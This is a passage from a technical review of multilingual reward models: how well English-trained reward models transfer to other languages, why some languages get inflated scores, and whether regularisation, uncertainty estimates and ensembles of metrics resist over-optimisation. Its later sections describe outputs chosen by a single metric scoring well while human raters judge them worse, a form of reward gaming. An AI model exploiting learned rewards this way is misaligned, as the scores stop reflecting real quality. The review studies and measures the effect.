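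The design also favours English. All the non-English training data was machine-translated, which can introduce errors. Translation can easily damage code and mathematical notation, and English training had some of its largest leads in reasoning. Cleaner text may explain part of the English advantage. Training on comparisons written by native speakers in each language would show how much of that advantage remains without translation errors.

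"Strong transfer" here also means strong relative to training on translations. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on English was right 90.0% of the time in English and 70.2% in Chinese, so its error rate roughly tripled. Still, when Hong and colleagues used English-trained reward models to choose preference pairs for DPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy improved in all four languages, by up to 9.3 percentage points. Reward models trained in the target language did no better.

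### Scores across 23 languages

*M-RewardBench* extended this kind of test to 23 languages and more than 20 models. The researchers translated RewardBench with Google Translate and removed items that depend on English, such as requests for rhymes. Every model scored lower than it did in English. Language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3% on average. Conventional reward models and DPO-trained policies used as reward models lost more than 8%, and the largest loss was over 13%. English and multilingual scores correlated at 0.92, so a model's English score was a good predictor of its multilingual ranking.

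Models that output a score were again weak on chat. URM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, lost 20.8 points on chat comparisons but only 3.4 on safety. Judgements on individual items could also change while overall accuracy stayed similar. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more accurate on average than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but its judgements matched its own English ones less often.

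Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the translations. Replacing a weaker translation system with Google Translate raised scores by 1 to 3 points, so a low score in Korean partly reflects translation quality. Most labels remained correct after translation. After the filtering, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the benchmark's preferred answer on 94% to 98% of the items they checked.

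Those results describe models from 2024, and newer ones do much better. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 88.2% across the benchmark's 23 languages, although all its preference data are in English. In the original study, the best conventional reward model, also with 8 billion parameters, averaged 76.2%, and the overall leader, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5%. The lead of prompted judges has narrowed, since Qwen3.6, a newer judge with 35 billion parameters, scored 90.8% in *CroCo*'s evaluation. RewardBench has been public since 2024, so some of the rise could come from training on similar questions.

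The benchmark classifies all 23 languages as medium- or high-resource, so the average of 88.2% is weak evidence of accuracy in a low-resource language such as Yoruba. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in low-resource Indian languages, and proposed giving the models a few retrieved examples as a remedy. Zhang and colleagues used the Skywork model to train policies in languages including Irish and Maltese, but acknowledge that they did not directly measure its ranking quality in each language.

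The loss in accuracy also depends on what the reward model judges. *DocReward* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on English, that judges the structure and style of documents. Its accuracy fell by 4.4 points in French, Spanish and Russian, about the same as the 4.8-point fall on unfamiliar kinds of document. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7.3 points in the same languages. This is probably an easy case, because headings, alignment and white space look much the same across these languages.

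### Training in more languages

An alternative to relying on transfer is to train in many languages. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, did this with process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the whole. They translated two English datasets of marked mathematical solutions into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese, then trained one model on each language alone and one on all seven. They used each model to score 64 solutions to each problem from MATH500 and picked the solution with the highest average step score.

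The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct. The new languages are Japanese, Bengali, Telugu and Thai.

| Model writing the solutions | Seven languages, trained on test language | Seven languages, trained on English | Seven languages, trained on all seven | New languages, trained on English | New languages, trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral, 7B | 42.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
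| Llama-3.1-math, 8B | 43.3 | 43.6 | 44.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeekMath, 7B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 41.9 | 43.7 |

(The paper prints the two Mistral averages for new languages as 39.1 and 39.4, which its figures for the individual languages do not support.)

Training on all seven languages was never worse on average, but the gains are small. In the DeepSeekMath row, the paper lists English-trained, English-tested accuracy twice, as 63.0% and 62.4%, though nothing in the design explains the difference. Gaps of half a point may therefore be noise. These figures also depend on the model that generates the solutions, because a reward model can select a correct solution only if one was generated. In Swahili, no reward model got above 31% with any of the three generating models.

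Wang and colleagues held the total number of training examples constant and found that average accuracy rose as they added languages, up to five, and then stopped rising, presumably because each language had fewer examples. Making just 1% of the mixture English brought a clear improvement, and a mixture with 70% English did better than English alone.

In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, the widest language coverage so far. These models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so they are closer to prompted judges than to a network with a reward head. The paper also tests R3, the group's earlier model family, which was trained only on English. The table shows percentage accuracy on the English RewardBench and on *M-RewardBench*.

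| Qwen3 size | English, before fine-tuning | English, R3 | English, mR3 | 23 languages, before fine-tuning | 23 languages, R3 | 23 languages, mR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 88.0 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| 8B | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 88.4 |
| 14B | 89.7 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 89.2 |

English-only training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's English accuracy by 1.3 points, while its accuracy in the 23 languages fell by 0.4 points. The multilingual models improved on both tests at every size. Anugraha and colleagues credit the multilingual data, but the R3 models in the table were trained on at most 14,000 examples, so more data of any kind might have produced some of the gain.

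Another comparison suggests that the number of training languages matters less than it seems. The Skywork model and the 8-billion-parameter mR3 both started from Qwen3-8B. Skywork was trained on preferences only in English and scored 88.2% across the 23 languages, while mR3 was trained on 72 languages and scored 88.4%. The results come from different papers, and the models differ in much besides language. But for well-resourced languages, plenty of English data can apparently bring nearly the same benefit as training on 72 languages.

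The language of the instructions also affects accuracy. Anugraha and colleagues got the highest accuracy when both the instructions to the judge and its reasoning were in English, even for answers in other languages. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, found a similar effect with a reward derived from a policy trained by DPO on English. The reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model. With responses kept in their own languages, the reward agreed with GPT-4o on 61% to 69% of pairs in Spanish, Russian, German and French when the prompt was in English, compared with 54% to 57% when the prompt was in the response's language. Translating the responses into English as well reduced agreement to 46% to 48%,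 no better than guessing.

That test used only 100 pairs per language, and Yang and colleagues drew them from pairs that the English-prompt reward had selected as far apart, which probably overstates that reward's accuracy. Even so, a drop in ranking accuracy may come partly from the model following a Korean prompt less well, and need not mean that it cannot judge a Korean answer.

Nobody has found a reliable way to predict which languages a reward model will transfer between. Wu and colleagues tested whether 123 features of grammar and sound were related to their win rates. Four looked significant before correction for multiple tests, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. In the process reward experiments, training on Russian gave the best results on French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai, none of which is closely related to Russian.

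### Why regularisation might help across languages

Regularising a reward model could reasonably be expected to make it rank better in new languages, but some steps in the argument have stronger evidence than others. The argument assumes that multilingual backbones already represent many languages well, and that preference training distorts those representations. If reward models transfer better when the representations are preserved, and regularising the hidden states helps preserve them, then a regularised reward model should lose less accuracy when the language changes.

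The safest claim is that backbones represent many languages well, at least those with plenty of text. Otherwise, reward models trained on English could hardly rank Korean answers. Hong and colleagues add indirect evidence from token embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent each token. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, these vectors had similar lengths for English, Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese tokens. In two models pretrained mainly on English, the vectors for English tokens differed in length from the rest. Similar lengths suggest balanced training but don't prove that a model understands the languages, and the check covered no low-resource language.

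To see whether preference training distorts the representations, the same researchers took passages that exist in all five languages. For each passage they collected the last hidden state in every language, stacked the five vectors as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁ to σ₅, from largest to smallest. Their measure is

f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅).

The value of f is 1 if the five hidden states are identical, and 0.2 if they have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another. If they have equal lengths and the cosine between every pair is 0.9, f is about 0.63. A rise in f during training means that the model represents the five versions more similarly than before.

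English training left f closest to its value in the original backbone, and Korean training raised it most. The shifts were larger in Llama than in Qwen, and translated training data also did worse on Llama. Accuracy roughly follows the same pattern. Averaged over all five test languages, the small Qwen model trained on Korean was 72.2% accurate, while the other four scored between 75.0% and 77.8%. With Llama, Korean and Chinese training gave similarly low accuracies of 71.3% and 71.2%.

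This correlation, across five training languages and two backbones, is the only direct evidence that transfer is better when training preserves the model's representations. Noisy translations could explain it, since training on them could both change the hidden states more and make the model's judgements worse.

A high f is also not clearly bad. A reward model that gave every text the same hidden state would have an f of 1 and could not rank anything. But f would also be 1 if the model gave each passage and its translations the same hidden state while keeping different passages apart. Such a model would transfer perfectly, because a Korean answer would get exactly the same score as its English translation. Both models have an f of 1 because f compares languages only within a passage. An unchanged f also does not show that the hidden states are unchanged, because rotating all five together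 leaves f the same.

Other results suggest that the distortion may be mild in recent models. R3's English-only training lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points across the 23 languages. The Skywork model scored 88.2%, above the 86.6% that Qwen3-8B reached as a prompted judge before any preference training, though this comparison is loose because scoring and prompting are different methods. If ordinary training distorts these models only slightly, there is little damage for regularisation to prevent. Similarly, freezing the backbone in the English experiments helped only when there were few preference comparisons to train on.

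The weakest step in the argument is the claim that regularising hidden states preserves what a reward model needs in other languages. GRM, which keeps training the backbone to predict text, raised accuracy on unfamiliar English comparisons. But apparently no one has published measurements of how its extra loss, computed on English text, affects hidden states for Korean or Yoruba text.

One result may count against the idea that preserving the backbone improves transfer. Training with LoRA adapters should disturb the backbone less than full fine-tuning does, but when Wang and colleagues compared the two for process reward models, full fine-tuning gave better results with both English-only and multilingual training. The evidence is limited, because their LoRA runs used batches of 64 examples instead of 8 and may have made too few updates. LoRA may also not have preserved the backbone's representations,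 since a small change to the weights can alter the hidden states a good deal.

A linear reward head scores quality along a single direction in the space of hidden states, which it learns from English. Preserving the Korean representations therefore helps only if good and bad Korean answers differ along roughly the same direction, an assumption of the argument that usually goes unstated. The accuracies above suggest that they often do. Chinese chat may be an exception, in which case a well-preserved backbone would not be enough there.

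### The missing comparison

A direct test would be to train otherwise identical reward models with and without the defence, and measure how much robustness the defence adds in each language. No such study was found for either regularisation or ensembles, though one may exist.

Published accuracy tables cannot fill the gap. URM is one of the few models in *M-RewardBench* with something like a defence, since it was designed to estimate its own uncertainty. The nearest conventional reward model there, BTRM, has a different base model (Qwen 2 with 7 billion parameters, where URM uses Llama 3.1 with 8 billion). The table shows their percentage accuracy in four languages.

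| | Greek | Hindi | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 73.3 | 72.9 | 79.8 | 64.0 |
| BTRM | 60.5 | 60.9 | 75.4 | 70.3 |
| Difference | +12.8 | +12.0 | +4.4 | −6.3 |

The difference may arise because the two backbones learned different amounts of Greek and Hebrew during pretraining. This explanation is simpler than a robustness gain, which would mean that estimating uncertainty helps enormously in Greek and does harm in Hebrew. The models' preference data may also differ. *M-RewardBench* doesn't include an otherwise identical model without URM's defence, which would be needed to isolate the defence's effect. Comparisons of R3 with mR3, or of Skywork with either, have the same problem.

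The experiment would need few resources. Hong and colleagues trained their reward models on four graphics processors, and *M-RewardBench* already has about 2,870 matching comparisons in each language. If the defended and undefended models differed in correctness on 15% of those items, the gain in one language would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The difference between the gains in two languages would have a standard error of about 1.0 point if their errors were independent, which is precise enough to distinguish a 5-point gain in English from a 1-point gain in Korean. The experiment would need several training runs with different random seeds to make sure that the result did not come from one lucky run.

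A version with GRM could also test the preservation argument. Because GRM's text-generation loss also works with web pages and books, a researcher could train one model with English text in that loss and another with text in many languages, while keeping the English comparisons the same. If the preservation argument is right, the multilingual text should raise accuracy in Korean or Yoruba even without comparisons in those languages.

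## Score levels and confidence in different languages

Training on comparisons does not prevent a reward model from scoring one language higher than another. Zhou and colleagues measured the size of these differences in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*.

### The same answers in 23 languages

They used four reward models to score every version of the prompts and answers from RewardBench and *M-RewardBench*, which contain the same items in 23 languages. URM and Skywork-Llama use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone, BTRM is built on Qwen 2, and Skywork-Gemma has 27 billion parameters. Four prompted judges, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, also rated the answers from 1 to 5, following instructions in the language of the answer.

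The judges gave the Hindi answers an average score of 3.71, the Greek versions 3.51, the English originals 3.25 and the Italian versions 3.20. M-Prometheus, the only one of the four judges trained for multilingual work, had the widest range between languages, at 0.68 points, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for the others.

The reward models also scored English lowest on average. They scored Greek highest, followed by Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian. Zhou and colleagues compared these averages with each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. The rank correlation was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to get higher scores. The ordinary correlation was weaker, at −0.58.

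The amount of text may not fully explain the scores. The five highest-scoring languages all use non-Latin scripts, and Indonesian scored almost as low as English despite having less text than most of the others. The pattern might not extend to low-resource languages, which the benchmark does not include.

Translation errors mean the versions are not exactly equivalent. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but *M-RewardBench* used Google Translate. Still, an error that makes an answer worse should lower its score, and the translations scored higher than the English.

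Two newer judges showed the same pattern. Their average scores differed between languages by 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1 mini and by 0.71 to 1.28 points for Qwen3-32B. Both judges are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### One threshold for every language

Zhou and colleagues then used the median score for each reward model and category as the acceptance threshold for all the languages. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest acceptance rates of any language, apparently averaged over the four reward models. The last column shows the gap after they subtracted each language's average score.

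| Category | Gap with raw scores | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

On safety items, Skywork-Llama ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but only 23% of the English answers passed the threshold, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For example, one prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse of its two answers, which accepts that premise, scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, about eight points higher. According to the paper, the English version fails the threshold and the Ukrainian one passes. That is hard to reconcile with a median threshold, because the model's median score on safety items was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. Both versions scored above those medians, so both should pass.

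Zhou and colleagues say these gaps occur despite ranking accuracy above 90%, but only BTRM averaged above 90% on chat and safety. The other three reward models averaged between 83.0% and 88.5%, and the published accuracies leave out Chat Hard, where the gap was largest. Acceptance rates still differed by up to 34 points among languages where accuracy exceeded 95%, which is better evidence for their argument.

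Subtracting each language's average score cut the gap by about 61%. The researchers estimated the averages from the same answers they then corrected, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on new data. Developers would need to use the same answers in every language, as the researchers did, or they might subtract real differences in quality.

Part of the remaining gap arises because scores are more spread out in some languages than others. After the correction, their standard deviation was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. Translation also raised or lowered the scores of individual answers by different amounts, which accounted for 18.8% of the remaining variation. Any correction by language, including a separate threshold for each one, depends on language identification, which is not always reliable.

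### A shifted scale or weaker judgement

Zhou and colleagues analysed only the worse answer in each pair, to avoid scores bunched at the top of the scale. They therefore found only that the worse answers score higher in languages with less text. This could happen because the reward model scores all answers higher in those languages, or because it is worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

Suppose a good English answer scores 4 and a bad one −4. If all Hindi scores are two points higher, the translations score 6 and −2. If there is no shift but the reward model is half as sensitive in Hindi, they score 2 and −2. The bad answer scores −2 in both cases, so that score alone is not enough to tell whether the scale has shifted or the model is less sensitive.

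Some of the results suggest weaker judgement in languages other than English. On both chat and safety, all four reward models were most accurate in English or equally accurate in English and another language. English scores were also the most spread out, as would be expected if the models separated good answers from bad ones more sharply in English.

The difference matters for training because a constant shift in scores cancels out within one language, but narrower gaps between scores do not. Lower sensitivity would also reduce a policy's incentive to switch languages, because a good answer would score lower after the switch. Scoring the better answers in the same way would show how much each explanation accounts for.

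It might also explain why other studies have found the opposite pattern. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites three studies in which prompted judges gave higher scores to answers in languages with more text. If those studies scored mostly good answers, weaker judgement would produce that result, though this is speculation. *MM-Eval* (2024), a benchmark that tests the consistency of scores as well as ranking, also found evaluators unfair and inconsistent in lower-resource languages. The evidence that score levels depend on language is therefore stronger than the evidence that they shift in any one direction.

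### Whether uncertainty explains the higher scores

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model expects less of text in a language it knows less well, and so scores it more generously. To measure uncertainty, they added up the backbone's surprise at each token of an answer:

surprise = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

Languages with higher average surprise tended to have higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 when the researchers combined the four reward models. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and URM's 0.35 was not statistically significant.

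The published figures suggest that this measure may be little more than a token count. For URM's backbone, total surprise averaged 9,441 for a Hebrew answer and 3,603 for an English one, but the average per token was almost the same, at 33.97 and 33.52. The totals therefore differ mainly because the Hebrew version contains about 2.6 times as many tokens. The per-token figures are also implausibly high, probably because of an error in the calculation. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give a surprise of only log 128,000, or about 11.8, per token, and a working language model scores far lower on ordinary English.

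Token count is a simpler possible explanation, but it does not fit all the results either. Reward models often favour longer answers, and the same answer takes more tokens in Hebrew. Within a single language, however, URM and Skywork-Llama tended to give lower scores to chat answers with higher total surprise, and higher scores to such answers on safety items.

Language also predicted scores after the researchers accounted for surprise. For Skywork-Llama on Chat Hard, surprise alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while surprise and language together explained 20.5%. Adding language improved the prediction significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category, all except URM on safety.

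Two of the prompted judges provide better evidence that scores are linked to uncertainty. The researchers sampled five judgements of each answer and measured how much the judgements varied in meaning. Languages with more variation had higher average scores, with rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. For individual answers the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.24, so a judge's uncertainty is a weak guide to whether it has overrated a particular answer.

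### URM and its closest relative

URM (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*) is designed to estimate its own uncertainty, so we can use it to see how such a reward model behaves across languages. It has a head that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for several attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores.

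URM, which predicts uncertainty, is a Skywork reward model trained further on the ratings in HelpSteer2. This training raised its accuracy on the English RewardBench from 92.5% to 92.9%, while an otherwise identical model without predicted uncertainty reached 92.0%. A policy trained with URM by PPO beat its starting point 60.2% of the time, and more often when the researchers penalised answers with high uncertainty. They tested the uncertainty estimates on arithmetic, as a stand-in for unfamiliar data, but not on other languages.

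The 92.9% comes from a version trained by regression. It draws a score μ + αs, where α is standard normal noise, and compares it with the human rating R. The average squared error is

(μ − R)² + s².

Training can always lower this error by shrinking s, however uncertain the prediction is. Lou and colleagues also trained a version by maximum likelihood, which estimated uncertainty better but ranked answers less accurately. Zhou and colleagues may have tested the regression version, whose predicted variance is a poor guide to its uncertainty.

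The rank correlation between that variance and score was 0.43 across languages and 0.58 across individual answers. A second measure, the disagreement between URM's attribute scores, had higher correlations of 0.73 and 0.92. But the attributes measure different qualities, so their scores may lie far apart even when the uncertainty in each is low. For example, an excellent answer can be very helpful without being verbose.

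The closest comparison for URM is Skywork-Llama, which has the same backbone and comes from the model family that URM started from. Depending on the category, language explained 1.5% to 3.2% of the variation in URM's scores and 4.0% to 16.5% of the variation in Skywork-Llama's. The next table shows each model's average score and accuracy (%, averaged over chat and safety) in eight languages. Each model's scores are in its own normalised units, so they show the order of the languages but not which model has larger gaps between languages.

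| Language | URM level | Skywork-Llama level | URM accuracy | Skywork-Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.30 | −1.24 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| French | −0.67 | −0.25 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Chinese | −0.17 | −0.70 | 84.5 | 88.0 |
| Korean | 0.14 | −0.38 | 87.5 | 86.0 |
| Ukrainian | 0.02 | 0.64 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| Hindi | 0.25 | 0.22 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| Greek | 0.89 | 0.76 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| Hebrew | 0.93 | 0.31 | 65.5 | 79.5 |

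URM no longer scores English far below everything else, but it scores bad Hebrew answers highest of all. It also ranks answers worst in Hebrew, getting only 56% of chat pairs right, compared with 74% for Skywork-Llama. These accuracies seem to be based on about 100 pairs per category, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance, though the Hebrew one probably isn't.

URM's smaller language effect is encouraging, but it may not come from the model's uncertainty estimates. The reward includes no penalty for uncertainty, and training on ratings also discourages arbitrary score levels, at least in the language of the ratings. Translation changed the scores of individual answers more unevenly under URM, and these differences accounted for 24.4% of the variation left after correction, compared with 14.8% for Skywork-Llama. Isolating the effect of predicting uncertainty would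 require testing Lou and colleagues' version without uncertainty prediction in the same languages.

### GRM outside English

There is less evidence about the regularised model GRM. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* includes two released versions, built on Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The researchers took 100 questions about cultural knowledge in each of ten languages, translated the answers into the other languages and scored them against the original prompts. If Δ is the difference between the scores of a translated answer and the original, their consistency measure is

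e^(−k|Δ|),

where k sets how quickly consistency falls as the scores move apart.

Consistency was low for most combinations of reward model and prompt language. Both GRM models seem to have been most consistent with English prompts, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was most consistent with Chinese prompts. The researchers suggest that these differences reflect the models' pretraining data, which was mostly English for Llama and Gemma and, by their account, mostly Chinese for Qwen. If so, GRM's text-generation loss could help preserve the imbalance, just as it might preserve other biases of the backbone model.

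A lower score for a translated answer is not always a mistake, because someone who asks a question in Korean may reasonably prefer an answer in Korean. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score doubles Δ and lowers consistency without changing any ranking.

Another experiment in the paper avoids part of this problem by comparing how each model's scores respond to two kinds of change in an answer. In Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, the researchers either changed the cultural content of a correct answer, which should make it wrong, or changed only its surface, for example by rewording it, removing the name of the culture or translating it. The Skywork model's scores responded mainly to the content, while those of both GRM models responded more to the surface. Regularisation evidently did not make the GRM models insensitive to language, though an ordinary reward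 model with the same backbone and data might have done worse.

GRM scored lower on the multilingual benchmark than on the English one, but it still ranked above FsfairX, an ordinary reward model with the same Llama 3 backbone. On the English RewardBench, Lou and colleagues list GRM at 91.5% and FsfairX at 84.4%, a lead of 7.1 points. On *M-RewardBench*, the cultural awareness paper reports 87.3% and 80.9%, a lead of 6.4 points. The two models probably differ in training data as well, so regularisation may account for little of this lead.

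### Confidence after translation

The gap between two scores also indicates confidence, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a probability. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether translation changes that confidence. They tested a small reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, with the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' study. They then machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish.

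Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into ten groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
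| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

If the reward model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, translating both texts into the new languages lowered confidence only from about 87% to 84%, while accuracy fell by almost eight points. When only the post was in another language, confidence fell more than accuracy, so calibration improved.

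LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect translated text from the scores alone, using

−log(e^r₁ + e^r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two summaries. The value is high when both scores are low. When both post and summaries were in another language, a translated example had a higher value than an English one about 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The translated summaries must therefore have tended to score lower, the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found with newer models. A detector of this kind would probably fail on a reward model that scores unfamiliar languages higher.

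These results come from one small 2023 model and translations by older systems, so the effects may differ in size in current reward models.

### What penalties and averages would do to the offset

Zhou and colleagues did not test any defence against over-optimisation, so what their figures imply for penalties and ensembles is inference.

If languages with higher scores also have higher uncertainty, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty should reduce the differences between languages. With a correlation of r between uncertainty and the score offset across languages, the best possible penalty leaves a fraction √(1 − r²) of the spread, so only a perfect correlation would allow it to remove the differences completely. For URM's predicted variance, with r at 0.43, about 90% of the spread would remain. Even for total surprise, with r at 0.81, 59% would remain. These are rough estimates because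 the published values are rank correlations. The penalty would also lower some deserved high scores within each language, because URM's predicted variance is higher for answers with higher scores.

Penalising disagreement between reward models could even widen the gap between languages. In the published averages, the four models' levels differed most for English, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.29 for Greek. Greek's average level is 1.08 above that of English, and subtracting one standard deviation from each would widen the gap to 1.21. Taking the lowest of the four levels for each language would widen it to 1.43. A penalty therefore counteracts the offset only if uncertainty is higher in the languages that score too high, which depends on how a developer measures uncertainty.

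Averaging several reward models should preserve any bias they share. The same published averages allow a rough test. The standard deviation of score levels across the 23 languages is 0.37 for URM, 0.45 for Skywork-Llama, 0.25 for BTRM and 0.21 for Skywork-Gemma, with a mean of 0.32. Averaging the four models' scores lowers it to 0.25, a reduction of about a fifth. If their biases were unrelated, the reduction would be nearly half. Averaging only the two Llama-based models reduces the spread by about a tenth.

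These calculations use average levels in each model's own units, so an ensemble of raw scores could give somewhat different figures. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds would probably keep more of the offset than these four models do, because its members share a backbone and training data. Measuring each member's offset on translated answers and subtracting it before combining the scores would be a more direct remedy than averaging or penalising disagreement.

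## Optimising against rewards in many languages

Machine translation is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a defence holds across languages. Translation researchers optimise against learned scores in dozens of languages, and bilingual raters can check the results by marking errors. The source sentence sets what a translation must convey, so raters in Hausa and German can judge versions of the same content.

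Many of these scores come from quality-estimation metrics, which rate a translation against the source sentence, without a reference translation. Such a metric is in effect a reward model whose prompt is the source sentence. The ones used here were trained on human ratings of translations. Google's MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. COMET-Kiwi, from the COMET family, predicts a quality score, where higher is better.

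Picking the best of n translations with a quality-estimation metric is ordinary best-of-n sampling. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses a metric u that compares a translation with a reference. A new sentence has no reference, so the samples y₁ to y_n stand in for one, and the method picks the yᵢ with the highest

[u(yᵢ, y₁) + … + u(yᵢ, y_n)] / n.

The winner is the translation most like the others. With 128 samples, finding it takes 16,384 comparisons. If u ignores the source sentence, a translation is more likely to win when it contains a mistake that most of the samples share.

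### Choosing translations with several metrics

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, applied both methods to Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old model, in 14 language pairs. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence and compared the chosen one with the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

Human raters judged the translations selected using the quality-estimation version of MetricX to be worse than the greedy ones, although automatic metrics scored them better. MetricX's own average error score fell from 1.16 to 0.35, which was inevitable because it was the score used for selection. XCOMET and COMET-Kiwi, which were not used in the selection, also scored the selected translations higher than the greedy ones.

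The raters covered six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Swahili and Hausa, and Chinese into English. They marked errors in translations of 400 passages per pair, and a weighted count of these gave a score from 0 to 25. No single metric generally improved on greedy decoding, and four made translations significantly worse in at least one pair. For example, translations into Malayalam got worse when they were chosen with either MetricX's quality-estimation version or a metric built for Indian languages.

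An ensemble of metrics did better. The researchers ranked the 128 translations of each sentence by each metric, then picked the one with the best average rank. Adding a constant to all of a metric's scores for one sentence doesn't change the ranks, so such constants can't distort the choice, although they can under the cautious ensemble rules. The best ensemble combined every metric whose licence allows commercial use, from neural metrics to simple counts of shared words. It clearly beat greedy decoding overall (p < 0.001) and came first in every language pair except English–Hindi.

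The next table gives human error scores for two of the pairs, by type of text. Lower is better.

| Text | Greedy | MetricX, quality estimation | COMET-Kiwi | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, news | 1.95 | 3.28 | 3.74 | 2.16 |
| English–German, reviews | 3.66 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| English–German, social media | 1.29 | 1.60 | 1.87 | 1.04 |
| English–German, speech | 3.59 | 2.60 | 3.83 | 2.88 |
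| Chinese–English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 4.16 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English, reviews | 2.28 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.58 |

COMET-Kiwi alone did worse than greedy decoding on all seven types of text. The ensemble did better on five and worse on news in both language pairs, though few differences within a single type are statistically significant.

Translations chosen by a single metric mostly failed on accuracy. In one Chinese example, a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET gave their best scores to a fluent translation that said the item was out of stock. Two other metrics scored that translation below the one from greedy decoding, and the ensembles didn't select it. Earlier studies had found that people did prefer translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest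 that older systems made more fluency errors, so the benefit of removing them outweighed the loss of accuracy.

Their data also give a rough estimate of what combining metrics adds in each language. The table shows Kendall's τ between human scores and three COMET-family metrics that used the 128 samples as references. The first row averages the three metrics' correlations, and the second gives the correlation for the average of their scores.

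| | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Hausa | English–Swahili | English–Hindi | English–Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate metrics | 0.300 | 0.123 | 0.110 | 0.199 | 0.092 | 0.160 |
| Combined | 0.348 | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.220 | 0.100 | 0.184 |
| Gain | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.024 |

Combining helped in all six pairs. Relative to the separate correlations, the gain ranged from 9% in Hindi to 18% in Hausa, so it did not shrink in the languages with less text. All the correlations are low, partly because some metric or the model itself had already picked nearly all of these translations as good.

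This is the best evidence that an ensemble can still protect against over-optimisation when the language changes. But only one rater scored each translation, and choosing the best of 128 samples moves the policy at most 3.9 nats from its starting point, much less than reinforcement learning can.

### Why a second metric is a poor check

XCOMET and COMET-Kiwi did not detect the damage because they share biases with MetricX. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference. It occurs when developers use the same metric, or closely related ones, to shape a system's output and then to evaluate it.

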